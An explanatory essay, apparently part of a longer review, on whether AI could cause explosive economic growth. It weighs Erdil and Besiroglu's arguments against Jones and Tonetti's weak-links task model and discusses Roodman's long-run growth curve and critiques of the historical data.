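Erdil and Besiroglu's argument from increasing returns relies on semi-endogenous models. If firms can copy existing factories along with their AI staff, 1% more capital produces 1% more output even without new ideas. With research as hard as Bloom and colleagues estimated, they find that growth still accelerates if inputs that nobody can expand reduce that 1% gain in output to as little as about 0.68%. They regard the argument as fairly strong because the same theory explains why growth accelerated in the distant past and why it did not in the twentieth century, when population growth slowed. They also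 allow that unknown bottlenecks may be holding growth down today, or may appear soon after AI replaces labour.

For the second driver they drop technological progress altogether and ask whether AI workers could multiply fast enough by themselves. Using the size of the US workforce and capital stock, they find that growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output invested. To estimate the cost, they use Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 hardware prices, that much computing cost about $15,000. An economy that invested a fifth of its output would then just reach 30% growth, and rich Western countries have historically saved about that much.

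The result is sensitive to the inputs. Carlsmith's higher estimate of 10^16 operations raises the cost to $150,000, and all output would then have to go into investment. The calculation also leaves out wear. If 30% of the capital wears out each year, Erdil and Besiroglu say the required investment share doubles to 40%. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies. An industrial robot for spot welding cost about $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one at that price, the economy would have to invest about 83% of its output.

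AI workers may also become cheaper for other reasons. Erdil and Besiroglu expected hardware to keep halving in price about every two and a half years, which would cut the cost of computing 16-fold in a decade. Developers can train a system once and copy the best version as often as they like. AI software may come to use computing power more efficiently than the brain does. The supply of hardware is also growing, and the total capacity of Nvidia chips in use doubled roughly every ten months in the six years to early 2026. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if software matched the brain's efficiency, those chips could run about 10 million virtual researchers, which is about as many researchers as the world has now.

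A subtler objection is that adding workers does not necessarily make anyone richer. Doubling the human population might double world output but leave income per head unchanged. AI workers presumably would not consume goods themselves, so output could grow only if existing people each consumed far more, and that might require better products, not just more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this objection has some merit, particularly if AI fails to speed up research. They reply that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest people in their own country would multiply output many times over without any new technology.

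Their third driver works even if growth later returns to normal. If machines become able to do 90% of tasks at almost no cost, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. At that elasticity, each task limits output in inverse proportion to the labour spent on it. Automating 90% of tasks removes nine tenths of these limits, which raises output tenfold. The workers from those tasks then move to the remaining tenth. Each remaining task gets ten times as much labour, which raises output tenfold again.

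Whether a 100-fold rise in output counts as explosive growth depends on how long it takes. Over ten years it means growth of about 58% a year, but over 50 years it means less than 10%. Growth would average more than 30% a year only if the rise took no more than about 17 years. The gain also shrinks quickly if machines can do fewer tasks. At the same elasticity, automating half of all tasks would raise output only fourfold.

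Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument less than the other two. It assumes that machines can do unlimited amounts of each automated task, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the number of people at work. If automation added only nine times as much labour as people already supplied, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. They also had no good evidence on what fraction of tasks would resist automation.

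### The odds they give

In the third version of their paper, Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century. They call this estimate tentative. They consider several counterarguments plausible, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and the prediction uses models well outside the conditions in which those models have been observed to work. They also say they have become more favourable to the idea than economists in general seem to be.

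Their estimate covers both the arrival of the AI and its effect on growth. In the October 2023 edition of their survey, Trammell and Korinek instead report it as a chance of about 50% that growth rises at least tenfold if AI that can do all human cognitive work arrives this century. That is a weaker claim, because it leaves open whether such AI will arrive. An even chance overall implies a better than even chance once the AI exists. If the chance of developing it by 2100 were 80%, for example, the chance of explosive growth given the AI would be about 63%. Davidson said only that the chance of explosive growth given such AI is above one third.

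## The case that unautomated tasks will slow the acceleration

Charles Jones illustrates the weak-links view with the steps behind an iPhone: design, manufacturing, marketing, retail and customer service. Suppose each step can handle 100 phones a day, and AI then makes four of the steps instant and free. The company still sells 100 phones a day, because the fifth step can't handle more. It can sell more by moving staff to that step, but its sales now depend entirely on how quickly people can do that work.

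Economists who think unautomated tasks will slow the acceleration of growth use the same kind of growth models as economists who expect explosive growth, and they agree that growth could explode if machines did everything. They disagree about the period before that, when machines do most tasks very well but people still do the rest, and they expect this period to be long.

The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986 one of these seals failed in the cold and destroyed the shuttle, even though the rest of the machine was very sophisticated. Jones says that making 17 of 20 links in a chain infinitely strong may have only modest effects, because the other three still limit what the chain can bear.

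The same logic can make the remaining human work more valuable. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because computers would soon read scans better. There are more radiologists today than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones argues that this is because radiologists do much besides reading scans, and automating even three quarters of a job's tasks can raise the pay of the people who do the rest. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since a self-driving car does the whole job.

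### Why unlimited output of some tasks leaves the total finite

In a 2019 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI. In the model that grew out of their work, total output Y depends on the amount Yᵢ that the economy produces of each task i:

Y = (Σ αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weights αᵢ show how important each task is, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. At σ = 0.5 it is −1, and the formula becomes much simpler:

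1/Y = α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + α₃/Y₃ + …

Each term on the right limits total output. Producing more of a task shrinks its term, but no term can fall below zero, so unlimited output of one task removes only that task's limit.

Suppose there are ten equally important tasks and the economy produces one unit of each, so Y is 1. If machines then supply unlimited amounts of nine of them, only the tenth term is left, and it limits total output to 10 at σ = 0.5 and about 2.7 at σ = 0.3. The phone company is the extreme case in which σ is 0, and output doesn't rise at all unless staff move to the slow step. At σ = 1 the limit disappears, and unlimited output of a single task would make total output infinite.

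Within each task, people and machines are still perfect substitutes, so people keep a task only while machines do it badly or expensively.

Aghion and his co-authors assumed the pace of automation and held the productivity of people and machines at each task constant. In 2024, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu modeled machines that also improve over time, which helps explain why capital's share of income stayed fairly stable through a century of automation. Capital's share rises when machines take over a new task, but it falls when they get better at tasks they already do, because those tasks become cheap.

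Jones and Tonetti (2026) combined these ideas with US data in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* and used the result to simulate the future. Their paper is still a draft, and the figures here come from version 0.4 (29 March 2026) unless otherwise noted.

They set σ at 0.3. Most studies of how easily capital can replace labour find an elasticity below 1, and one literature review put the average at 0.3. In the model, that elasticity is an upper limit on σ, because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks.

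Their other evidence comes from computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the share of US business income paid to owners of computing equipment is small. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%. If σ were above 1, such a huge increase in cheap computing should have raised that share. This is good evidence about computers used as tools, though it may be a poorer guide to AI that takes over tasks no computer could do before.

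### The one-off gain from perfect automation

The model gives a simple formula for the effect of automating some tasks perfectly. Call the share of total costs that goes to those tasks s. In a competitive economy, a group of tasks has the cost share

αⱼ × (Yⱼ/Y)^((σ−1)/σ)

Here αⱼ is the group's total weight and Yⱼ is its output. The shares add up to 1, so the tasks that AI doesn't automate have a share of 1−s.

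Now let machines produce unlimited amounts of the automated tasks. Their term in the production function falls to zero, and only the term for the untouched tasks is left. Dividing this by the old level of output, raised to the same power, gives

(new Y ÷ old Y)^((σ−1)/σ) = 1−s

Raising both sides to the power σ/(σ−1) then gives the gain:

new Y ÷ old Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which makes up about 2% of US output, and to all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Workers receive about two thirds of national income, and Jones and Tonetti assume half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third.

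| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Gain from unlimited free software | Gain from unlimited free cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

(The draft gives 18% for cognitive work at σ = 0.3, but the formula comes to 19%.)

Even if companies could have any program they wanted for free, the economy would be only a few percent larger, whatever the elasticity (σ). The estimates for cognitive work are much less certain, because output rises by a fifth at σ = 0.3 but more than triples at σ = 0.75.

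Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar calculation from Jones's published essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The gain is again 19%, but for cognitive labour that makes up half of all inputs. With a share of one half, the formula gives 19% only if σ is about 0.2. If σ were 0.3, the gain would be about 35%.

These are one-time gains in the level of output. If AI took a decade to automate all cognitive work, a gain of 19% would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth over that decade, and a gain of 50% would add about 4 points. Growth would then fall back. Even the smaller gain would nearly double the usual growth of income per person for those ten years. That is far more than Acemoglu's forecast but far short of explosive growth.

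The formula also leaves out two effects that would make the gain larger. One is any speedup in research, which Jones and Tonetti add later in their simulations. The other is any extra output from people who used to do cognitive work, because the formula holds the output of the untouched tasks fixed. If those people moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive there as the people already doing them, output could rise by up to half again, and the total gain at σ = 0.3 would be as much as 78%.

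This second omission is why Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a tenfold rise for a cost share of 90% at σ = 0.5. Erdil and Besiroglu moved every worker into the remaining tasks and got a 100-fold rise. An accountant can't become an electrician overnight, so the smaller figure is a better guide to the first few years. Over several decades, people would retrain and new workers would choose different careers, so the larger figure becomes more relevant.

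### How much automation has contributed to growth

To measure the effect of past automation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but instead used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that finds sources and writes reports on them.

For each sector, the tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that existed throughout the period, such as installing windshields in a car factory. It estimated how much of each task machines did in different years. On average, machines did 33% of the tasks in the US private business sector in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

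The economy gains almost nothing when a machine first takes over a task, because a firm switches when the machine can do the job as cheaply as the worker, say for $100. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving and people hardly do. If the machine's productivity rises 3.6% a year faster than the worker's, and wages and the price of using machines stay the same, the machine will do the job for about $70 ten years later.

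That 3.6% is Jones and Tonetti's own estimate for the private business sector since 1950. They reached it by splitting the growth of total factor productivity into two parts:

productivity growth = (people's improvement + other sources) + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

"People's improvement" here means people getting better at a given task, after allowing for education. The estimate starts from a measure of labour productivity that grew by 2.3% a year. Part of that growth came from automation, because as machines take over tasks, workers move into the remaining ones, which are the tasks that limit output. With σ at 0.3, automating 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year raises this measure by about 2.4% a year. That is slightly more than the total growth, which leaves −0.1% a year for people's improvement and other sources combined.

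Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year and capital received about 35% of income, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points faster than people. In the computer industry, the gap was at least 9.5 points.

Jones and Tonetti offer a reasonable test of the odd-sounding idea that people have barely improved. They ask how much better a college graduate today would be than one in 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer. They doubt the difference would be large.

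They then asked what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950. Machines would have kept improving at the same rate, but only at the tasks they already did, a third of the total. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, whereas it actually rose to 42% by 2023. Better machines would therefore have mattered less and less to the economy, and at least 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared.

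| Sector | Year in which automation stops | Productivity growth lost |
|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 28% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 50% |
| Computers | 1987 | 20% |

The 87% figure is sensitive to σ and to ChatGPT's estimates. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, meaning that productivity would have shrunk without new automation. If machines took over tasks at only half the rate ChatGPT estimated, they improved barely faster than people.

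If the estimate is roughly right, it supports the idea in Jones's "business as usual" scenario that growth would have slowed without the great inventions. It also means that growth depends heavily on how fast machines take over new tasks, and AI could change that pace.

### Simulating the next century

The simulations add research to the model. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on finding new ideas, which make machines much better at their tasks and people slightly better at theirs. Better machines take over more tasks in both research and production. This raises output and therefore research spending, so the next round of ideas comes sooner. Jones and Tonetti call this feedback a flywheel.

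Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas get harder to find, with φ at −2, close to the estimate by Bloom and colleagues. They also assume that the population grows by 1% a year, firms invest a fifth of output, and people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year. They chose the 0.5% by judgement, because their historical estimates showed only that the figure was low.

The model has two versions with different rates of machine improvement. In the private-business version, AI continues the broad pattern of automation since 1950. In the computer version, machines in every industry improve as fast as machines in the computer industry have.

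The history of automation can't show whether machines will ever do the last few tasks, so Jones and Tonetti ran each version with three endings. In the first, machines eventually do everything. In the second, people always do some tasks, but their share shrinks towards zero. In the third, a fixed 3% of tasks always needs people. The draft's examples of work that machines may not take over for decades include caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

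| What machines eventually do | Private-business version | Computer version |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | Slow acceleration for about 75 years, and an explosion later | Nearly 10% growth by 2040, infinite income before 2060 |
| All but a vanishing share of tasks | The same 75 years, then a very slow climb towards 19% a year | Nearly 10% growth by 2040, infinite income before 2060 |
| 97% of tasks | The same 75 years, then an eventual fall towards 0.5% a year | Rapid acceleration, then an eventual fall towards 0.5% a year |

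In the private-business version, growth of income per head rises from 2% to only about 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth, or about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. That change would be hard to notice. For 75 years, no one could tell from the growth figures which of the three endings was coming, because the paths look the same until few tasks are left to automate.

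Income distribution eventually differs just as much. If machines do everything, capital receives all income. If people keep 3% of tasks, capital's share falls to zero, because unlimited machine output is worth almost nothing and only the human tasks remain scarce. If the human share of tasks shrinks without ever reaching zero, capital's share settles at about 36%, close to its present level.

In the computer version, growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks must always stay with people, income becomes infinite before 2060, so growth must pass 30% between 2040 and 2060. As with the other models that predict infinite output, the equations must fail before then.

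The simulation begins in 2020, and the US economy has not been growing at 4.2% since then. The result is therefore better read as a delay of about 40 years from whenever machines throughout the economy start improving as fast as computers have, rather than as a set of calendar dates.

### Why the acceleration is slow

The shape of both paths depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. A 1% rise in total output pays for more research, and in the long run the resulting ideas and automation raise income per head by Φ percent. If Φ is above 1, each round of growth produces a larger one and growth explodes. If Φ is below 1, the feedback gradually fades, and growth settles at a rate that depends on how fast the population grows:

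long-run growth of income per head = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

This formula applies when people's share of tasks shrinks without ever reaching zero. In the private-business version, Φ is 0.95, so with population growth of 1% a year, the long-run growth rate is 19%. That is close to the rate that defines transformative AI, but the economy approaches it extremely slowly. With population growth of 0.5% a year, the long-run rate would be half as high, and if the population stayed constant, economic growth would eventually stop.

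In the computer version, Φ is about 2, far above the level needed for an explosion, but growth still takes four decades to explode. Each round of ideas automates only some of the tasks people still do, and the remaining tasks hold back output until the next round. Automating most of the economy brings only part of the gain, and much of the rest comes when the last few human tasks are automated.

Small changes in the assumptions can decide whether growth explodes at all. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, used σ = 0.5 and the historical pace of automation. Φ was 1.40, so growth exploded even if people always kept a vanishing share of tasks, though by a rough calculation this took 178 years. In the March version, σ was 0.3 and Φ was 0.95, and growth no longer exploded in that case. The forecast for the next few decades changed much less. The January version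 had output 4% above trend in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060, while the March version had 3% and 13%. The claim that growth would rise slowly at first is therefore much more secure than anything the model implies about the 22nd century.

In slides from May 2026, Jones showed a faster version of the fast case, with growth reaching 13%. He called it "Moore's Law everywhere", after the long-running trend of rapid improvement in computer chips. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post from July, dates that figure to 2040 and gives σ as 0.2. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks robots will match people at general physical work around 2030. He believes Jones and Tonetti's model would produce roughly his forecast given his assumptions about robots.

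### A forecast of acceleration

In all of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth rises for decades, and it slows again only if some essential tasks permanently need people. Jones says in his talks that growth could explode, "but slowly!" Forecasters sometimes cite weak links as a reason to expect that AI will never change the growth rate much, but Jones and Tonetti don't draw that conclusion.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones notes that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Large gains have to wait until machines can do the vast majority of such tasks. In the talks, he illustrates the delay with self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since a robot race in the desert in 2005.

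He still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also thinks the harms could arrive sooner than the benefits, because breaking one link is enough to break a chain. An AI that is superhuman at programming might add little to output for years, but a criminal could use it immediately to hack a bank or a virus laboratory.

If some tasks always needed people, they would limit how far output could rise, but the economy could still grow very quickly this century before reaching that limit. Suppose machines perfectly automated 95% of the economy by cost and people kept the other 5% forever. With σ at 0.3, the one-off gain formula gives a 3.6-fold rise in output. If everyone moved into the remaining tasks and was equally useful there, output could rise up to 72-fold. Spread over 20 years, the smaller gain would mean growth of about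 7% a year and the larger one about 24%.

The two versions of the model have opposite implications for transformative AI by 2100. If machines keep improving and taking over tasks as they have since 1950, growth comes nowhere near 20% a year this century, even if machines will eventually do everything. If they improve throughout the economy as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth explodes within about 40 years unless people keep some essential tasks permanently. Jones and Tonetti regard these as extremes and expect the truth to lie between them. Even if the faster pace began only in 2050, the explosion would come by about 2090.

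## Whether the long history of growth is a precedent

Output per person has grown steadily, at about 2% a year, only for the past 150 years. Over the past 10,000 years, the world economy's growth rate rose about a hundredfold. Davidson estimates that it was roughly 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE (fast enough to double output in about 2,300 years), 0.3% in 1400 (230 years) and 3% in 1900 (23 years). The first tenfold rise took about 6,000 years, and the second took a few hundred.

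If a third tenfold rise followed the same pattern, growth would reach 30% within decades. Whether to expect that depends on what made growth speed up in the past and whether the figures for early centuries are good enough to show a pattern.

### A curve that ends in 2047

A simple formula describes an economy that grows faster as it gets bigger:

growth rate = c × Y^B

Y is world output and c is a constant. If B is 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. If B is above 0, growth is super-exponential. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated B at 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BCE. (He was a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy.)

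With B at 0.55, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes about 14 and the one after that about 9. The periods shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to only 63 years, which is why the formula gives infinite output at a finite date.

The growth rate then depends only on how far away that date is:

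growth rate = 1 ÷ (B × years left)

This gives growth of about 0.18% a year when 1,000 years are left, 1.8% when 100 are left and 18% when 10 are left. Each tenfold rise in the growth rate takes a tenth as long as the one before, which roughly matches the historical figures. Output follows a power law, so it rises by a fixed multiple each time the years left fall by a fixed multiple.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language account of the work, plots this curve against the historical figures, with the end date set at 2047. The curve fits so well that the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like ripples on it. Extended forward, it gives output of $500 trillion in 2037, about $31 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and infinity in 2047.

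A curve of this kind has failed as a forecast before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and predicted, evidently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and the rate has since halved.

### Roodman's model of history

The smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman added them with mathematics that financial economists use to model share prices. In his model, a random shock hits output at every moment and its effects carry forward, so a plague that delays one invention also delays whatever would have followed from that invention.

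His main data series starts in 10,000 BCE with output of $1.6 billion, or 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. He found the parameters that made this history most likely and then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one sample of 20, output exploded by 3000 BCE in one history and still had not exploded by 5000 CE in others. The actual record mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

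Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. But when run forward from 2019, the model gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output, and a chance of only about 1 in 10^69 that output would never explode. Davidson used the same model to estimate the first year of growth above 30%, and got a median of 2043 with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

Errors in the ancient data hardly change these dates. Roodman raised and lowered all his figures according to their uncertainty, by almost a factor of three for the earliest ones, and the median date of infinite output stayed between 2043 and 2050.

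The model does worse on the past 300 years. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the earlier pattern implied. When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Growth since 1960 has been slower than the model predicts, and output since 1990 has been between the 20th and 30th percentiles. The model fails badly when applied to income per head instead of total output. In its median simulated history, income per head becomes infinite by 6600 BCE.

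The model fits the general rise in growth but not the largest acceleration in the record or the steady growth that followed, so there is little reason to trust its narrow range of dates.

Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally either. He also simulated an economy that wears down its natural resources as it grows. Output takes off as before, but then resources collapse and output falls to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that it could collapse as well as explode. Andrey Korotayev also finds that simple curves of this kind fit the past remarkably well, but he interprets the date when they reach infinity as a turning point after which change slows. A good fit to the past is therefore compatible with both forecasts.

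### Starting from today's growth

Roodman's formula gives growth of about 7% in 2020, when 27 years were left, but recent growth has been about 3%. Starting from the wrong rate makes a large difference to the forecast. Under the same formula,

years for growth to rise from g₀ to g₁ = (1/g₀ − 1/g₁) ÷ B

With B at 0.55, growth takes about 20 years to rise from 7% to 30%, but about 55 years to rise from 3% to 30%.

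Davidson built a variant of Roodman's model that keeps the historical tendency for growth to rise but starts from the current growth rate. Its median first year of explosive growth is 2082, about 40 years later than in Roodman's model, with an 80% range of 2035 to 2870. Davidson gives his variant more weight than Roodman's model.

Taken at face value, Roodman's version implies that explosive growth by 2100 is very likely, and Davidson's implies that it is somewhat more likely than not. Both estimates extrapolate from past data without explaining why growth in the richest countries stopped accelerating. If the cause of the acceleration has disappeared, both are far too high.

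### Why the acceleration stopped

The usual explanation for the acceleration is a feedback loop between people and ideas. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so better farming led mainly to larger populations. Larger populations produced more ideas, which raised output and so supported still more people.

This loop broke when births fell in the richer countries after about 1880, a change demographers call the demographic transition. The decline later spread to most of the world, and the average number of children per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Higher output now made people richer and better educated, but it no longer led to more people.

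The timing fits reasonably well. Davidson found clear acceleration in income per head in the United States, England and France in data starting in 1700, some in data starting in 1800, and very little after about 1900. World growth kept rising for longer because poorer countries were catching up.

Acceleration has paused before, but the current pause looks different. World output rose only 1.7-fold between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, and not at all between 1200 and 1400, before acceleration resumed. By contrast, world output has risen more than fivefold since 1970, and output in the leading economies has risen 10- to 15-fold over about 120 years, both without acceleration. In a model where growth depends on the size of the economy, increases that large should have sped up growth, which suggests that something systematic changed.

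Growth may instead have stopped accelerating because ideas became harder to find. Davidson tested this in several growth models and found that if higher output had continued to increase the population, growth would have kept accelerating despite the steep decline in research productivity during the twentieth century. He also found that the demographic transition would have ended the acceleration even if research had stayed much easier. These results favour the demographic explanation, but they come from models, and Davidson remains uncertain about the cause.

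The best direct evidence that larger populations produce more technology comes from a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer. He compared five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. All five began with hunter-gatherers. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population.

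Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But larger populations also lived on larger landmasses, which had more plants and animals to domesticate and more neighbours to trade with. Either advantage could have produced the same ranking. Davidson lists this as a question that needs more research. Kremer's comparison makes the link between people and ideas more plausible, but five cases are too few to show how strong it is.

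If the demographic explanation is right, the long record is no reason to expect explosive growth by default, because the conditions that produced the acceleration have ended. The record is a precedent only if AI can replace labour and so restore the feedback loop. On this explanation, the chance of explosive growth by 2100 depends mostly on the chance of developing such AI, and the record is not evidence about that.

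Even then, the precedent is limited, because the old feedback loop never raised growth above a few percent a year. It shows that this kind of feedback can make growth accelerate, but not that growth could reach 30% a year.

### Was growth accelerating before the industrial revolution?

Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed drafts of Davidson's report, questioned whether growth had accelerated steadily. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he argued that the early data are too poor to establish that growth rose with the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century.

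The figures for early centuries are partly guesses. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates Roodman used, wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Later estimates tend to agree with theirs mainly because historians copied and adjusted one another's figures.

Estimates of income are weaker still. For most dates before 1500, Roodman had no direct figure for world income per head, so he assumed it rose and fell with population. That assumption can be wrong. Historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the same land, but in Roodman's series, world income per head falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

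Davidson accepts that the data are too uncertain to rule out roughly constant growth between 5000 BCE and 1600 CE. His own checks suggested that growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution, but he notes that Garfinkel reached a different conclusion after a longer analysis. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with steady acceleration.

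If growth was roughly constant until 1600, the main change in the record is a single slow rise, between about 1500 and 1900, from one growth rate to a much higher one. Davidson says that most research on very long-run growth describes a structural change of this kind around the industrial revolution. Roodman's model underestimated output in 1820, 1870 and 1913, which also supports a structural change.

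In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel said that if growth did not accelerate steadily, each era most likely had an irregular mix of growth rates, with a rough upper limit on how fast the economy could grow. On this view, the industrial revolution raised that limit.

Roodman replied that critics should test whether B is above 0. Garfinkel's paper mostly tests whether B equals 1, as Kremer's population estimates suggested, but any value above 0 implies super-exponential growth. The correction is fair, but it doesn't improve the early data. Roodman also accepted that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past.

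Discarding the oldest data doesn't settle whether growth accelerated continuously or in a single step. Davidson refitted Roodman's model to shorter periods, and it still put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 above 50% if the data began in 1300 or earlier. But growth rose between 1300 and 1900 on either view, and a model that assumes continuous acceleration will project further acceleration even if that rise was a single step.

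The step-change view makes explosive growth by 2100 less likely but doesn't exclude it. Anyone who uses this view to rule out another step has to explain why there won't be one. Robin Hanson treated history as a series of separate growth eras and extrapolated from the differences between them. According to Roodman, Hanson suggested that output in the next era would double within days. His extrapolation is very weak evidence because it rests on so few past transitions, but it shows that someone can doubt steady acceleration without expecting steady growth.

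A step up in total growth can also come from smooth growth in one sector. Suppose a sector makes up 1% of output and doubles every two years, while everything else grows by 3% a year. Total growth starts at about 3.4%. After eight years the sector makes up roughly a tenth of output and total growth is about 7%. After 15 years it makes up half and total growth exceeds 20%. This requires the sector's share of the economy to keep rising, so it won't happen if the sector's products become cheap and other things become the bottleneck, as the weak-links view predicts.

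### Growth of 30% has never happened

No large economy has sustained growth much above 10% a year. China came close to that rate while it was adopting technology that richer countries had already developed, an advantage the world as a whole doesn't have. Critics conclude that growth of 30% a year is too far outside experience to take seriously.

Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have failed twice before. In 1750, world growth had never exceeded about 0.3%, so a forecaster who trusted past experience would have ruled out the 3% growth that came later. Someone in 5000 BCE would have ruled out 0.3% for the same reason.

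This is a good answer to anyone who thinks growth can't leave its historical range, but it is less convincing about timing. The rise from 0.3% to 3% took more than 150 years, and only 74 remain until 2100, so a tenfold rise by then would have to be faster than any before it. Davidson answers that each tenfold rise has come faster than the last, and that someone in 1700 would have been wrong to expect the next one to take thousands of years, as the last one had. But that answer depends on the steady acceleration that Garfinkel disputes, because if the industrial revolution was a single step, there is no trend towards faster steps.

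The lack of precedent therefore lowers the odds of explosive growth by 2100, especially for someone who doubts the early data. But it can't bring those odds close to zero, because the one well-documented acceleration raised growth far above any earlier rate.

### What ignorance allows

Someone who distrusts all these theories can still argue that nobody should rule out another rise in growth, because growth has risen greatly in the past and nobody fully understands why. Davidson calls this the ignorance story. Based on the historical data alone, he would neither rule out explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently expect it.

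The argument is a reason not to confidently dismiss transformative AI this century, but it doesn't produce a probability, because the estimate depends on whether we count in years or in doublings of output. Suppose the record since 10,000 BCE contains one step up in the growth rate, the industrial revolution. One step in about 12,000 years suggests a chance of less than 1% of another in the 74 years to 2100. But output doubled between 15 and 16 times over those 12,000 years, and at 3% growth it will double about three more times by 2100. One step per 15 or 16 doublings suggests a chance of about 20%.

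The second method makes more sense if economic activity produces new technology, since far more research and investment happens in a year today than in a year of the Bronze Age. The first makes more sense if steps in growth depend on rare historical accidents. Choosing between them requires some theory of growth, but the ignorance story is meant to work without one. Either figure could also be too high, because another step might not raise growth to 30%.

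Someone who doesn't know why growth rose also can't be sure that it won't fall, and 120 years of steady growth in the leading economies is evidence that conditions have changed. For someone who knows only the growth record, a probability of a few percent by 2100 is as defensible as one of 20%. A much higher figure requires a reason to think that the old feedback between output and labour will return.

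## Whether every essential task can be automated

Economists who expect explosive growth and those who expect weak links to delay it use largely the same model, but they disagree about three of its inputs. The first is the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), which determines how much the remaining human tasks limit output. The second is the speed of automation, which determines how long that limit lasts. The third is whether people keep some tasks permanently.

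### How essential the remaining tasks are

Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 for σ matches the average in a literature review by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues (2022). Other recent estimates are higher. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021) found values between 0.5 and 0.7, and Alwyn Young (2025) found about 0.4 to 0.5. All these estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour, so in the model they are upper limits on σ.

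The predicted gain in output depends on which estimate is used. By the one-off gain formula, unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by about 158% if σ is 0.7, but by 19% if σ is 0.3.

The right value of σ also depends on how much time firms have to adjust. Suppose a law firm's AI drafts contracts in minutes, but a partner still reads every one. The firm can't produce more contracts than its partners can read, so σ is close to zero. Over several years, the firm could standardise its contracts so that most don't need a partner to read them. The partner's reading was essential only to the old way of working. A value of σ measured in today's workflows can therefore be too low for a forecast that runs to 2100.

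Two studies of software, where AI has advanced furthest, describe a bottleneck in an existing workflow and a company that changed its workflow to get around a bottleneck.

### More code, few more releases

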